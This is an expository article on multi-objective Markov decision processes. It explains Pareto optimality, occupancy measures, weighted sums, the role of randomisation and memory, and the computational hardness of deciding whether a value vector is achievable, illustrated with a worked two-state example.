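# Pareto, Lorenz, ordered-regret and lexicographic optimality in Markov decision processes: definitions and computational limits

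## Decision processes with several rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, the process is in one of several states, and a decision-maker picks an action and collects a reward. The process then moves to a next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Engineers and economists use MDPs to model robots, control systems and manufacturing lines. The usual task is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes long-run reward.

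A Markov decision process can have several reward functions. They may represent different objectives, such as saving distance, time and energy when planning a vehicle's route, an example from *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013), or they may represent the rewards of different people. Each policy then has a list of total rewards, one for each function, and there may be no obvious way to rank two lists: (3, 1) is higher than (2, 2) in the first reward but lower in the second. "Optimal policy" is therefore undefined until we choose a rule for comparing lists.

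Researchers have proposed several ways to compare lists that give a policy's value on each objective. Under Pareto dominance, one list is better than another only if it is at least as good in every entry and better in some entry. Lorenz dominance adds a preference for even distributions. Ordered weighted regret measures each objective's shortfall from its best value and gives the largest shortfalls the most weight. Lexicographic order ranks the objectives by importance and uses a lower one only to break ties. The amount of computation needed to find an optimal policy depends heavily on which comparison is used and on whether policies may randomise.

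### States, policies and value vectors

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) set out the standard model, which has finite sets of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and gives an expected reward r(s, a). The starting state is drawn from a distribution p₀. With n objectives, r(s, a) is a vector of n numbers, and the objectives share the same states, actions and transition probabilities.

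A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite. For example, at γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A γ close to 1 gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones.

A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, can use the whole record of past states and actions, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. A randomised policy may choose among actions by chance, while a deterministic policy always picks one action. Perny and colleagues follow common usage in defining a deterministic policy as a function from states to actions, which makes it stationary too. Grand-Clément points out that these distinctions matter in practice, because a history-dependent policy requires storing the whole history, and a randomised one is awkward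 to defend when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

The value vector of a policy lists its expected discounted total reward for each objective from a given start. The running example has two states, two objectives and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action a gives rewards (2, 0) and action b gives (0, 4), and both lead to state 2. In state 2, action a gives (0, 2) and action b gives (1, 1), and both lead back to state 2.

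In state 2, playing a forever earns (0, 2) at every step, for a discounted total of (0, 4), while playing b forever earns (2, 2). From state 1, a policy earns its first reward plus half of its discounted total from state 2. We name each deterministic policy with two letters, its action in state 1 followed by its action in state 2.

| Policy | First reward | Half the value of state 2 | Value vector from state 1 |
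|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| ab | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| ba | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |
| bb | (0, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 5) |

### Why one reward is easy

With a single reward function, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, and optimal from every starting state at once. Such a policy is called uniformly optimal. To find one, solve the equation that Richard Bellman published in 1957:

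V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. V(s) is the best total that anyone can collect from s. The equation works because the best way to continue from s′ does not depend on how the process got there.

Grand-Clément's proof first treats the right-hand side as an operation that turns one guess for V into another. Applying it to two different guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so exactly one V solves the equation. The proof then considers any policy, history-dependent or not, that starts in s, runs for one step and receives V of the state it reaches as a final reward. Its total is at most V(s), since the equation already takes the maximum over actions. The same bound holds when the policy runs for more steps, and the contribution of the final reward shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, so the policy's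 true total is also at most V(s). A policy that picks a maximising action in each state collects exactly V(s), so it is optimal from every starting state.

An optimal policy need not be uniformly optimal. If it starts in state 1, it can choose bad actions in states it never reaches without lowering its value from state 1. With one reward the distinction hardly matters, because the standard algorithms return a uniformly optimal policy anyway. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation until V converges.

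### Occupancy measures

Bellman's equation computes values state by state. A second method looks at how often a policy uses each action, and it extends to several rewards with almost no change. The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t), summed over all steps t.

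The policy's total reward is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in x. Any occupancy measure satisfies x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for each state s′,

Σ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s, a),

where the left-hand sum runs over actions and the right-hand sum over all pairs of state and action. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a survey first presented in 1995, read x as a flow: what leaves a state equals what starts there plus what arrives, discounted, from elsewhere. Maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints is a linear program, a kind of problem for which fast and reliable software has existed for decades.

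A solution x gives a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), where the sum is over all actions b. If the sum is zero, the process never visits s, and the policy can choose any action there.

In the two-state example, starting in state 1, the flow constraints reduce to x(1, a) + x(1, b) = 1 and x(2, a) + x(2, b) = 1. The second total is 1 because the process is in state 2 from the second step onwards, and the discount weights of those steps sum to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. The possible occupancy measures form a square whose corners are the four deterministic policies. A policy that chooses a or b with equal probability in state 1 and always plays b in state 2 has x(1, a) = x(1, b) = 0.5 and x(2, b) = 1. It earns 0.5 (2, 0) + 0.5 (0, 4) + (1, 1) = (2, 3).

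*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) restates the known result that, for a fixed starting distribution, every policy has a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure and hence the same value vector. Memory therefore makes no new value vectors achievable. For example, one history-dependent policy plays a in state 1, a on first reaching state 2, and b from then on. In state 2, its occupancy is 0.5 for a and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 for b. The matching stationary policy chooses a or b with equal probability at every visit to state 2, and both policies earn (2.5, 1.5). The stationary policy may have to be randomized. Here the history-dependent policy is deterministic, but none of the four deterministic stationary policies earns (2.5, 1.5).

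Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging policies state by state, and confusing the two gives wrong answers. Grand-Clément gives an MDP in which the first move leads to one of two intermediate states, and a different action leads to the goal from each. One policy goes left and the other goes right. Each then takes the correct action to the goal, but would take the wrong action in the state it never visits. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that misses the goal half the time. If we instead average their occupancy measures and divide by each state's total to recover a policy, the wrong actions get probability zero, because neither policy ever takes them.

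### The shape of the achievable set

The achievable set is the set of all value vectors that the allowed policies can produce. When policies may randomise, it has a simple shape, which can be derived from the occupancy measures. The flow constraints define a polytope, a many-sided solid bounded by finitely many linear inequalities. Its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure puts no weight on the actions the policy avoids. If it were a mixture of two others, they would also put no weight on those actions, because weights are never negative, so all three would be the same. Conversely, every corner of a polytope is the only maximiser of some linear function. Here a linear function is a reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal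 policy, so the corner must be that policy's occupancy measure.

Value vectors are a linear function of x, so the achievable set is a linear image of that polytope. Grand-Clément and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) both state that, for discounted rewards, the achievable set is therefore a convex polytope, the smallest convex set containing the value vectors of the deterministic policies. In the example, it is the parallelogram with corners (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 6).

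*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the corresponding results for long-run average costs. It also notes that every corner of the achievable set comes from a deterministic policy, but that a deterministic policy may give a point that is not a corner. For instance, if state 2 in the example had a third action that pays (0.5, 1.5), playing b and then this action forever would earn (0.5, 5.5), which is halfway along the edge from (0, 6) to (1, 5).

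Everything above allows randomised policies. Deterministic policies give only separate points, without the convex set between them. To restrict the linear program to deterministic policies, Perny and colleagues add a variable d(s, a), equal to 0 or 1, for each state–action pair. They allow at most one 1 in each state and require (1 − γ) x(s, a) ≤ d(s, a), which forces x(s, a) to zero wherever d(s, a) is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which general solvers can take exponentially long to solve.

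Shared transition probabilities matter as much as randomisation does. Grand-Clément also treats the case in which each objective has its own transition probabilities. Suppose that under the first objective's model, the first action ends the process with a total of 1 and the second action waits. Under the second objective's model, the first action waits and the second ends the process with a total of 4. At γ = 0.5, playing the first action and then the second earns 1 under the first model and 2 under the second. A stationary policy that earns 1 under the first model must always play the first action, so it waits for ever under the second model and earns nothing. Memory helps here because no single occupancy measure describes both models. Even maximising the plain average of two such objectives is NP-hard (explained below).

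### Weighted sums

The oldest way to handle several rewards is to merge them into one. Each objective gets a nonnegative weight, with at least one weight positive, and the weighted sum of each reward vector's components becomes the new reward. Because expectation is linear, a policy's value in the resulting single-reward MDP is the weighted sum of the components of its value vector. The results for ordinary MDPs then apply, including Bellman's equation and the existence of a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

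With weights 0.6 and 0.4 in the example, the weighted reward in state 1 is 1.2 for a and 1.6 for b, and in state 2 it is 0.8 for a and 1 for b. The best action is b in both states, with a total value of 2 in state 2 and 1.6 + 0.5 · 2 = 2.6 in state 1. The policy bb is therefore optimal for these weights, and the weighted sum of its value vector is also 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 5 = 2.6.

No weights select aa, which is worth (2, 2). For aa to be at least as good as ab, the weights must satisfy 2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 3w₁ + w₂, so w₂ ≥ w₁. For aa to be at least as good as bb, they must satisfy 2w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ w₁ + 5w₂, so w₁ ≥ 3w₂. With non-negative weights, both hold only if the two weights are zero. If the weights sum to 1, ba is best while w₁ is below 1/2, bb is best from there to 2/3, and ab is best above 2/3. Geometrically, (2, 2) is the lower-left corner of the parallelogram, and increasing a weighted sum with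 non-negative weights requires moving up or to the right. The coin-tossing policy worth (2, 3) dominates aa. But none of the other three deterministic policies is at least as good as aa in both objectives, so a decision-maker who cannot randomise may have good reason to want aa, even though no weights select it.

Even with randomisation, choosing weights may not produce the trade-off we want. The vector (2, 3) lies on the edge between (1, 5) and (3, 1), and the only weights that make it optimal, 2/3 and 1/3, make both ends of the edge just as good. An algorithm that returns deterministic policies will therefore return one of the ends. Luo and Pappas point out more generally that sweeping through the weights is neither tractable nor enough to construct every efficient trade-off.

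Functions other than weighted sums can capture preferences that weights miss, but they break Bellman's equation, which needs rewards to add up over time. Suppose the decision-maker must use a deterministic policy and wants to maximize the lower of the two objective values. From state 2, action b is best, since (2, 2) has a minimum of 2 and (0, 4) has a minimum of 0. Working backwards with b fixed in state 2 leaves only the policies ab and bb, each with a minimum of 1. But the best policy from state 1 is aa, which has a minimum of 2, even though b is the better action when starting from state 2.

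### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. For an MDP, the input is the table of transition probabilities and rewards, written out in digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length. People often use the name for other problems solvable in polynomial time too. Solving an ordinary MDP is one of these, because it can be done by linear programming, which takes polynomial time.

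Not every sensible algorithm for MDPs is that fast. Ronald Howard's policy iteration, introduced in 1960, evaluates the current policy, switches to a better action in every state that has one, and repeats. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it can take exponentially many rounds in the number of states, even when transitions are deterministic. Littman and colleagues had explained that the method takes polynomial time when the discount factor γ is fixed, so the exponential cases with discounting need γ to approach 1 as the MDP grows.

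They also left open whether MDPs have a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the data have. They pointed out that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs would give one for MDPs. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has found such an algorithm for linear programs.

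NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. Deciding whether some deterministic policy earns at least a given amount in every objective has the same form. A proposed policy can be checked by solving a system of linear equations for each objective, but an MDP with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ policies to try.

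A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. Researchers usually prove this by translating a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Whether P equals NP remains open, so most results that rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem carry the condition "unless P = NP".

Showing that a problem is NP-hard does not prove that it needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed and which says that 3-SAT, the best-known NP-hard logic problem, needs time exponential in its number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm is far from polynomial and gives no new result for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers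 add up to a target.

PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because an algorithm can try every candidate in turn and reuse the same memory. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and even checking a proposed answer to it may be infeasible.

Problems that are hard to solve exactly can often still be approximated. An approximation scheme is an algorithm that takes a problem and an error margin ε and returns an answer within a factor 1 + ε of the best, in polynomial time for each fixed ε. A fully polynomial approximation scheme must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε. For an input of length n, a running time of n²/ε meets this requirement, but n to the power 1/ε does not. At ε = 0.01, these running times are 100n² and n¹⁰⁰ steps, and n¹⁰⁰ is already about 10³⁰ when n is 2.

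## Pareto-optimal policies

Pareto dominance compares value vectors without weights. One vector weakly dominates another if it is at least as large in every component. It dominates the other if it is also larger in at least one component, and strictly dominates it if it is larger in all of them. For example, (3, 1) dominates (3, 0), but not strictly.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy has a value vector that dominates its own. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it. Suppose state 1 of the two-state example had a third action with reward (2, −1) that leads to state 2. Taking this action and then b forever gives value (3, 0). This policy is not Pareto-optimal, because ab has value (3, 1), but it is weakly Pareto-optimal, because no policy has a value above 3 in the first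 objective.

### What the definition must fix

Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on where the process starts and on which other policies it is compared with. Perny and colleagues fix a probability distribution over starting states and compare the policies' average value vectors under it. In the two-state example, three choices of start give the following vectors.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From either state with probability 1/2 |
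|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (2, 2) | (0, 4) | (1, 3) |
| ab | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| ba | (0, 6) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| bb | (1, 5) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 3.5) |

From state 1, all four policies are Pareto-optimal among deterministic stationary policies, because any policy that does better than another on the first objective does worse on the second. The same is true from state 2. But if the process is equally likely to start in either state, bb dominates aa.

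If the start is fixed at state 1 and policies may randomise, choosing between ab and bb with a fair coin earns (2, 3), so aa is no longer Pareto-optimal. The front is the broken line from (0, 6) through (1, 5) to (3, 1), and every point on it is the value vector of some policy. From state 2, aa stays Pareto-optimal even against randomised policies, because all achievable value vectors lie on the segment between (0, 4) and (2, 2).

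A deterministic policy that can count steps can give b any total discount weight y between 0 and 1 by choosing the steps at which to play b in state 2. It then earns (2 + y, 2 − y) if it began with a, and (y, 6 − y) if it began with b. These vectors fill two opposite sides of the achievable parallelogram, and (2, 2) is again Pareto-optimal among these policies. Reaching the other two sides requires randomization, because they mix the two actions in state 1, which the process visits only once. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025), a study of maintenance planning, credits a 1982 paper by Douglas White with the observation that non-stationary policies can offer Pareto-optimal trade-offs that no deterministic stationary policy matches.

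The set of policies used for comparison matters even more when each objective has its own transition probabilities. In Grand-Clément's example from the previous section, each action ends the process under one model and waits under the other. Every stationary policy, randomised or not, is Pareto-optimal among stationary policies, but each is dominated by some policy with memory. For example, always playing the second action earns (0, 4), while playing it once and then switching to the first earns (0.5, 4). The rest of this section assumes that the objectives share their transition probabilities.

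### Supported and unsupported vectors

A Pareto-optimal vector is supported if it maximises some positively weighted sum of the objectives among the competing policies, and unsupported otherwise. Among the deterministic stationary policies starting in state 1, the vectors (0, 6), (1, 5) and (3, 1) are supported, while (2, 2), the vector of policy aa, is unsupported.

Any policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum. If a weight is zero, the maximiser may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. For example, with the extra action described above and weights 1 and 0, the policies worth (3, 1) and (3, 0) tie, although the first dominates the second.

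Finding one Pareto-optimal policy therefore requires only choosing positive weights and solving a single ordinary MDP. The solution is a uniformly optimal deterministic policy, so it is Pareto-optimal for every starting state and distribution, even against policies that randomise and use memory. In the example, weights 0.6 and 0.4 give bb, so bb is Pareto-optimal in this sense.

When policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal vector is supported. Grand-Clément proves this with linear programming duality. For example, because (2, 3) is Pareto-optimal, it is the only achievable vector with a first component of at least 2 and a second of at least 3, so it maximises the sum of the components under those two bounds. By duality, (2, 3) is still a maximiser without the bounds if we add a suitable non-negative multiplier to each component's coefficient in the sum. Here the multipliers are 1 and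 0, which change the coefficients from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1. The new coefficients are always positive because the multipliers cannot be negative. With weights 2 and 1, the weighted sum of (2, 3) is 7, and no corner of the parallelogram exceeds it.

Unsupported vectors therefore appear only when some policies, usually the randomised ones, are not allowed. The maintenance study's method searches for deterministic policies but leaves out any that a randomised policy dominates, so that it can find the rest by solving weighted-sum problems. In the two-state example, it would discard (2, 2).

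Maximising the smallest component does find (2, 2) among the deterministic policies. Grand-Clément shows that every maximiser of the smallest component is weakly Pareto-optimal and that at least one is Pareto-optimal when the achievable set is compact. Among these maximisers, any with the largest sum of components is Pareto-optimal. The difficulty is computational. *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) proved that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can realise a given vector is NP-complete, and *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for just two objectives.

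### Randomisation with discounted rewards

Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that, with discounted rewards, stationary policies reach every Pareto-optimal vector, although they may have to randomise, often in only a few states. Luo and Pappas show that, for long-run average costs, a policy can reach any point on an edge of the front by randomising in at most one state, while other points may require randomising in as many states as there are objectives. In the two-state example, the policies ab and bb differ only in state 1, so randomising there produces the whole edge between (3, 1) and (1, 5).

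A policy can randomize once at the start, choosing a deterministic policy to follow from then on, or randomize each time it visits a state. The two methods generally need different probabilities to achieve the same expected return. Consider a process that starts in state A, where it can stay or cross to state B, from which it cannot return. Each step taken from A gives a reward of (1, 0) and each step taken from B gives (0, 1). With discount factor γ = 0.5, staying forever returns (2, 0) and crossing at once returns (1, 1). Choosing between these two policies with a fair coin at the start gives an expected return of (1.5, 0.5). A policy that randomizes on each visit to A must stay with probability 2/3 to match it.

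A stationary policy that crosses with probability 1/3 at each visit to A earns the same as the fair mixture. This probability comes from averaging the occupancy measures of the two policies in the mixture. The policy that stays uses "stay" a discounted total of 2 times, and the policy that crosses uses "cross" once. The fair mixture therefore has totals of 1 and 0.5, which gives a crossing probability of 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Crossing with probability 1/2 at each visit would instead earn (4/3, 2/3), a different point on the same front.

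### Undiscounted goals

Suppose the same process has no discounting, and the two objectives are the probability of ending up in A forever and the probability of ending up in B forever. Achieving (½, ½) then requires both randomisation and memory. A policy can achieve it by tossing a fair coin once and remembering the result. A stationary policy achieves (1, 0) if it never crosses, and (0, 1) if it has any positive probability of crossing at each step, because it then eventually crosses with probability 1. A deterministic policy cannot achieve (½, ½) even with memory, because it either crosses at some step or never does.

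Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) study goals of this kind in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. Their objectives are the probabilities that a system's whole run satisfies certain properties, such as "every request from client 1 eventually gets a response". They find that a policy may need both randomisation and memory, even when the question is only whether some probabilities can be positive or equal to 1. In the crossing process, for example, a policy has a positive chance of settling in each place only if it randomises and remembers that it has decided to stay.

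Etessami and colleagues show that stationary randomised policies suffice for a simpler kind of objective, the probability of reaching a target state where the process stops. In their introductory example, one action reaches the first target with probability 0.6, another reaches the second target with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. Randomising once among the three actions gives the whole Pareto front. The proof is harder than in the discounted case because, without discounting, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite. They therefore first transform the MDP so that the flow equations have a finite solution.

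Long-run average rewards lead to the same difficulty. If each step in A gives reward (1, 0) and each step in B gives (0, 1), stationary policies in the crossing process achieve only the long-run averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), the end points of the front, while a remembered coin toss gives an expected average of (½, ½). *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) shows that randomised policies with finite memory are in general necessary and sufficient for reaching all achievable vectors of expected averages. The crossing process contradicts an earlier paper's claim that stationary randomised policies can come as close as desired to every point on the front.

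### One random choice at the start

In the crossing process, one coin toss was enough. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose there are d objectives, each of which can be any measurable function of the whole run, and all have finite expected values under every policy. Then any achievable vector of expected values can be achieved by choosing at random, once at the start, among at most d + 1 deterministic policies and following the chosen one throughout. These policies may use memory.

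Mixing can be necessary, for example, for a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike often delays. The commuter wants a high probability of arriving within 40 time units and a short average journey. The deterministic policies include always cycling, always waiting for the train, and trying the train a fixed number of times before cycling. No deterministic policy gives the commuter both a probability above 90% of arriving on time and an average journey below 27 time units. But the commuter can meet both requirements by choosing at random, before setting out, between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling.

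A randomised policy can toss all its coins in advance and then follow the deterministic policy that results. Its value vector is therefore an average of the vectors of deterministic policies, perhaps infinitely many of them. Main and Randour show that a weighted average of finitely many of these vectors gives the same value vector, which is why mixing suffices. The bound d + 1 comes from Carathéodory's theorem. With two objectives, the theorem says that every point in a polygon lies in a triangle whose corners are corners of the polygon. A Pareto-optimal vector needs only d policies, because it lies on the boundary of the convex set, in a face with at most d − 1 dimensions. Two policies are therefore enough for any point on the front in the two-state example.

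The condition of finite expectations matters. Suppose a policy may stop at any step, stopping at step k pays 2ᵏ, and never stopping pays nothing. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to stop will stop at step k with probability 1/2ᵏ. Each k therefore adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. Every deterministic policy has a finite expected payoff, and so does any mixture of finitely many of them. These mixtures can still have arbitrarily large expected payoffs, which is consistent with a second theorem by Main and Randour. They proved that when expected values are always well defined but may be infinite, mixtures of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can approximate every achievable vector.

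The theorem applies only to expected values. A policy that tosses a coin at every step can produce infinitely many action sequences, and no mixture of finitely many deterministic policies has the same distribution over them. With discounted rewards, a stationary randomised policy needs no memory but may randomise at every visit to a state, while a mixture of deterministic stationary policies randomises once, at the start, and must remember the outcome.

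### Dynamic programming with sets of vectors

Bellman's equation stores the best total obtainable from each state. With several objectives there may be no single best vector, so the natural replacement stores a set of vectors U(s) for each state. For each action, it combines the immediate reward with one vector from the set of each possible next state, in every possible way:

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) u(s′), with u(s′) taken from U(s′).

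It then pools the results for all actions and discards the dominated vectors. In 1982, White proposed equations of this kind for undiscounted processes with a finite number of steps, and many later papers relied on them.

*A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) shows that White's equations can give wrong answers. White considers deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the step number. The counterexample has two states, s₁ and s₂, two actions and three decisions, so there are 64 such policies. Evaluating all of them from s₁ gives six Pareto-optimal vectors, but White's equations give thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the 64 policies achieves.

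The recursion produces this vector by assuming that a policy in s₁ at the third decision plays the first action if the process was in s₁ at the second decision, and the second action if it was in s₂. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this. With one objective, the action never needs to depend on the past, because some continuation from s₁ is best however the process got there, but with several objectives, different Pareto-optimal continuations can suit different pasts.

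Mifrani proves that the equations are correct if policies can remember past states, if transitions are deterministic, or if there are at most two decisions. Randomisation also makes the extra vector achievable. A policy that always plays the first action, except in s₁ at the third decision, where it plays it with probability 9/11, earns the same (30.0, −7.8). This is the probability that a process in s₁ at that point was also in s₁ one step earlier.

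Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, extend the recursion to discounted problems that run forever, using randomised policies that may depend on the step number. They show that it holds for each state's full set of achievable vectors, including dominated ones. In the two-state example, the set for state 2 is the segment from (0, 4) to (2, 2). Halving it gives the segment from (0, 2) to (1, 1), and adding all mixtures of the rewards (0, 2) and (1, 1) gives back the original segment. For state 1, adding all mixtures of (2, 0) and (0, 4) to state 2's halved segment gives the parallelogram of achievable vectors.

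Like White's, this recursion may combine different policies for different next states. That is allowed here because a policy with memory can follow such a combination, and by the theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues there is a randomised policy without that memory that achieves the same vector from the given start.

The sets for separate states do not, however, show what a single policy can earn from all of them. From state 1, ab earns (3, 1), and from state 2, aa earns (0, 4). No single policy that depends only on the current state and the step number earns both. Such a policy must play b at every later visit to state 2 to earn (3, 1) from state 1, but must always play a there to earn (0, 4) from state 2. To keep track of such conflicts, Feinstein and colleagues also study the set of all value functions, each of which lists one policy's vectors from every state.

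This set satisfies its own Bellman equation. Combining any rule for the first action with any value function in the set gives another value function in the set, and every value function in the set arises in this way. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one has more than one solution. The empty set also satisfies it, and the true set of value functions is the largest solution. To show that it is the largest, Feinstein and colleagues start from any function in any solution and expand the equation step by step, recording the rule used at each step. These rules form a policy, and discounting shrinks the remaining term to zero, so the function is that policy's value function.

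## Deciding whether a value vector can be achieved

Given an MDP and a target vector with one number for each objective, the achievability problem is to decide whether some allowed policy earns at least the target in every objective. In the two-state example, starting in state 1, ab earns (3, 1) and therefore meets the target (2, 0.5), although no policy earns exactly (2, 0.5).

A constrained MDP is the optimisation version of the same problem, where the goal is to maximise one objective subject to bounds on the others. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. Any algorithm for achievability also solves constrained MDPs to any desired precision. The procedure keeps the bounds fixed and guesses a value for the remaining objective, then raises the guess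 if some policy meets the whole target and lowers it if none does.

### Randomised policies and one linear program

With discounted rewards and randomised policies, a single linear program decides whether a value vector v can be achieved. Its unknowns are the entries x(s, a) of an occupancy measure. There is one flow equation per state and one inequality per objective, Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ vᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward for objective i and vᵢ is its target. Any solution can be converted into a stationary policy that meets all the targets. The program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of objectives.

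In the two-state example, let u = x(1, a) and v = x(2, b), both between 0 and 1. A policy then has value (2u + v, 6 − 4u − v). The target (2, 3) is achievable with u = 0.5 and v = 1. The target (2.5, 2.5) requires 2u + v ≥ 2.5 and 4u + v ≤ 3.5. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives u ≤ 0.5, so v would have to be at least 1.5, but v is at most 1.

No policy can achieve (2.5, 2.5), because the target's weighted sum with weights 2 and 1 is 7.5, and no policy has a weighted sum above 7. Because the achievable set is convex, such weights exist for every target that randomised policies cannot meet. A "no" answer can therefore be checked as easily as a "yes" answer.

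A similar method works for long-run average rewards. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives algorithms that run in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and, in most cases, in the number of objectives. The targets can also include guarantees about individual runs, for example that 95% of connections to a download service reach an average speed of at least 5 Mbps. If each objective has its own guarantee and its own probability, the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of objectives.

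The linear program requires all objectives to share a discount factor. An occupancy measure depends on the discount factor, so objectives with different factors need different occupancy measures, all produced by the same policy. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best stationary policy under constraints is NP-hard when the factors differ, even if the policy may randomise.

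### Many goals to visit

Without discounting, the number of objectives can matter much more. Suppose a fair coin toss sends the process to a state called heads or a state called tails. The process then moves to a common state, where the policy chooses left or right. Goal 1 is to visit heads or left, and goal 2 is to visit tails or right. The objectives are the probabilities of reaching the two goals.

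A policy with memory can go right after heads and left after tails, which meets the target (1, 1). A stationary policy that goes right with probability p reaches goal 1 with probability 1 − p/2 and goal 2 with probability 1/2 + p/2. These add up to 3/2 for every p, so no stationary policy meets the target. Stationary policies are enough when the process stops at the first goal it reaches, as described above. Here the process continues, so the action has to depend on which goals remain.

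The usual remedy is to add this record to the state. With k goals, the enlarged MDP has up to 2ᵏ copies of each original state, one for each set of goals already visited, and a linear program solves it. Thirty goals can require over a billion copies of each state. For a fixed number of goals, the method is still polynomial in the size of the original MDP. Etessami and colleagues point out that in typical applications the MDP is far larger than the list of required properties, so treating the number of goals as fixed is often reasonable.

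When the number of goals is part of the input, the problem is PSPACE-hard, a result that Delgrange and colleagues credit to Randour, Raskin and Sankur. The explanation starts from a logical formula whose variables come in a fixed order, each introduced by "there is a value" or "for every value". A list of clauses follows, and each clause requires at least one of its settings, such as "x is true" or "y is false", to hold. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and solvable with polynomial memory.

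The formula translates into an MDP that goes through the variables in order. The policy sets each "there is" variable, and a fair coin sets each "for every" variable. Each setting is a state, and each clause is a goal made up of the settings that satisfy it. Every sequence of coin tosses has positive probability, so a policy visits all the goals with probability 1 only if its choices satisfy every clause for every sequence. Such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true.

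The heads-or-tails example is the translation of "for every x there is a y such that (x or not y) and (not x or y)", with x true for heads and y true for right. The formula is true because y can copy x, and the policy that meets the target does the same. Exponential-time algorithms can solve the general problem. In 2019, Delgrange and colleagues did not know whether polynomial memory is enough.

### Deterministic policies and subset sums

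Delgrange and colleagues mention practical reasons to rule out randomisation. It makes a system's behaviour harder to reproduce and debug, and a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design.

Excluding it can substantially reduce the main reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. From the left, staying yields 0 in both rewards, and moving yields 1 in the main reward and −1 in the constrained reward. From the right, the only action yields 1 in both. The expected constrained reward must be at least 0.

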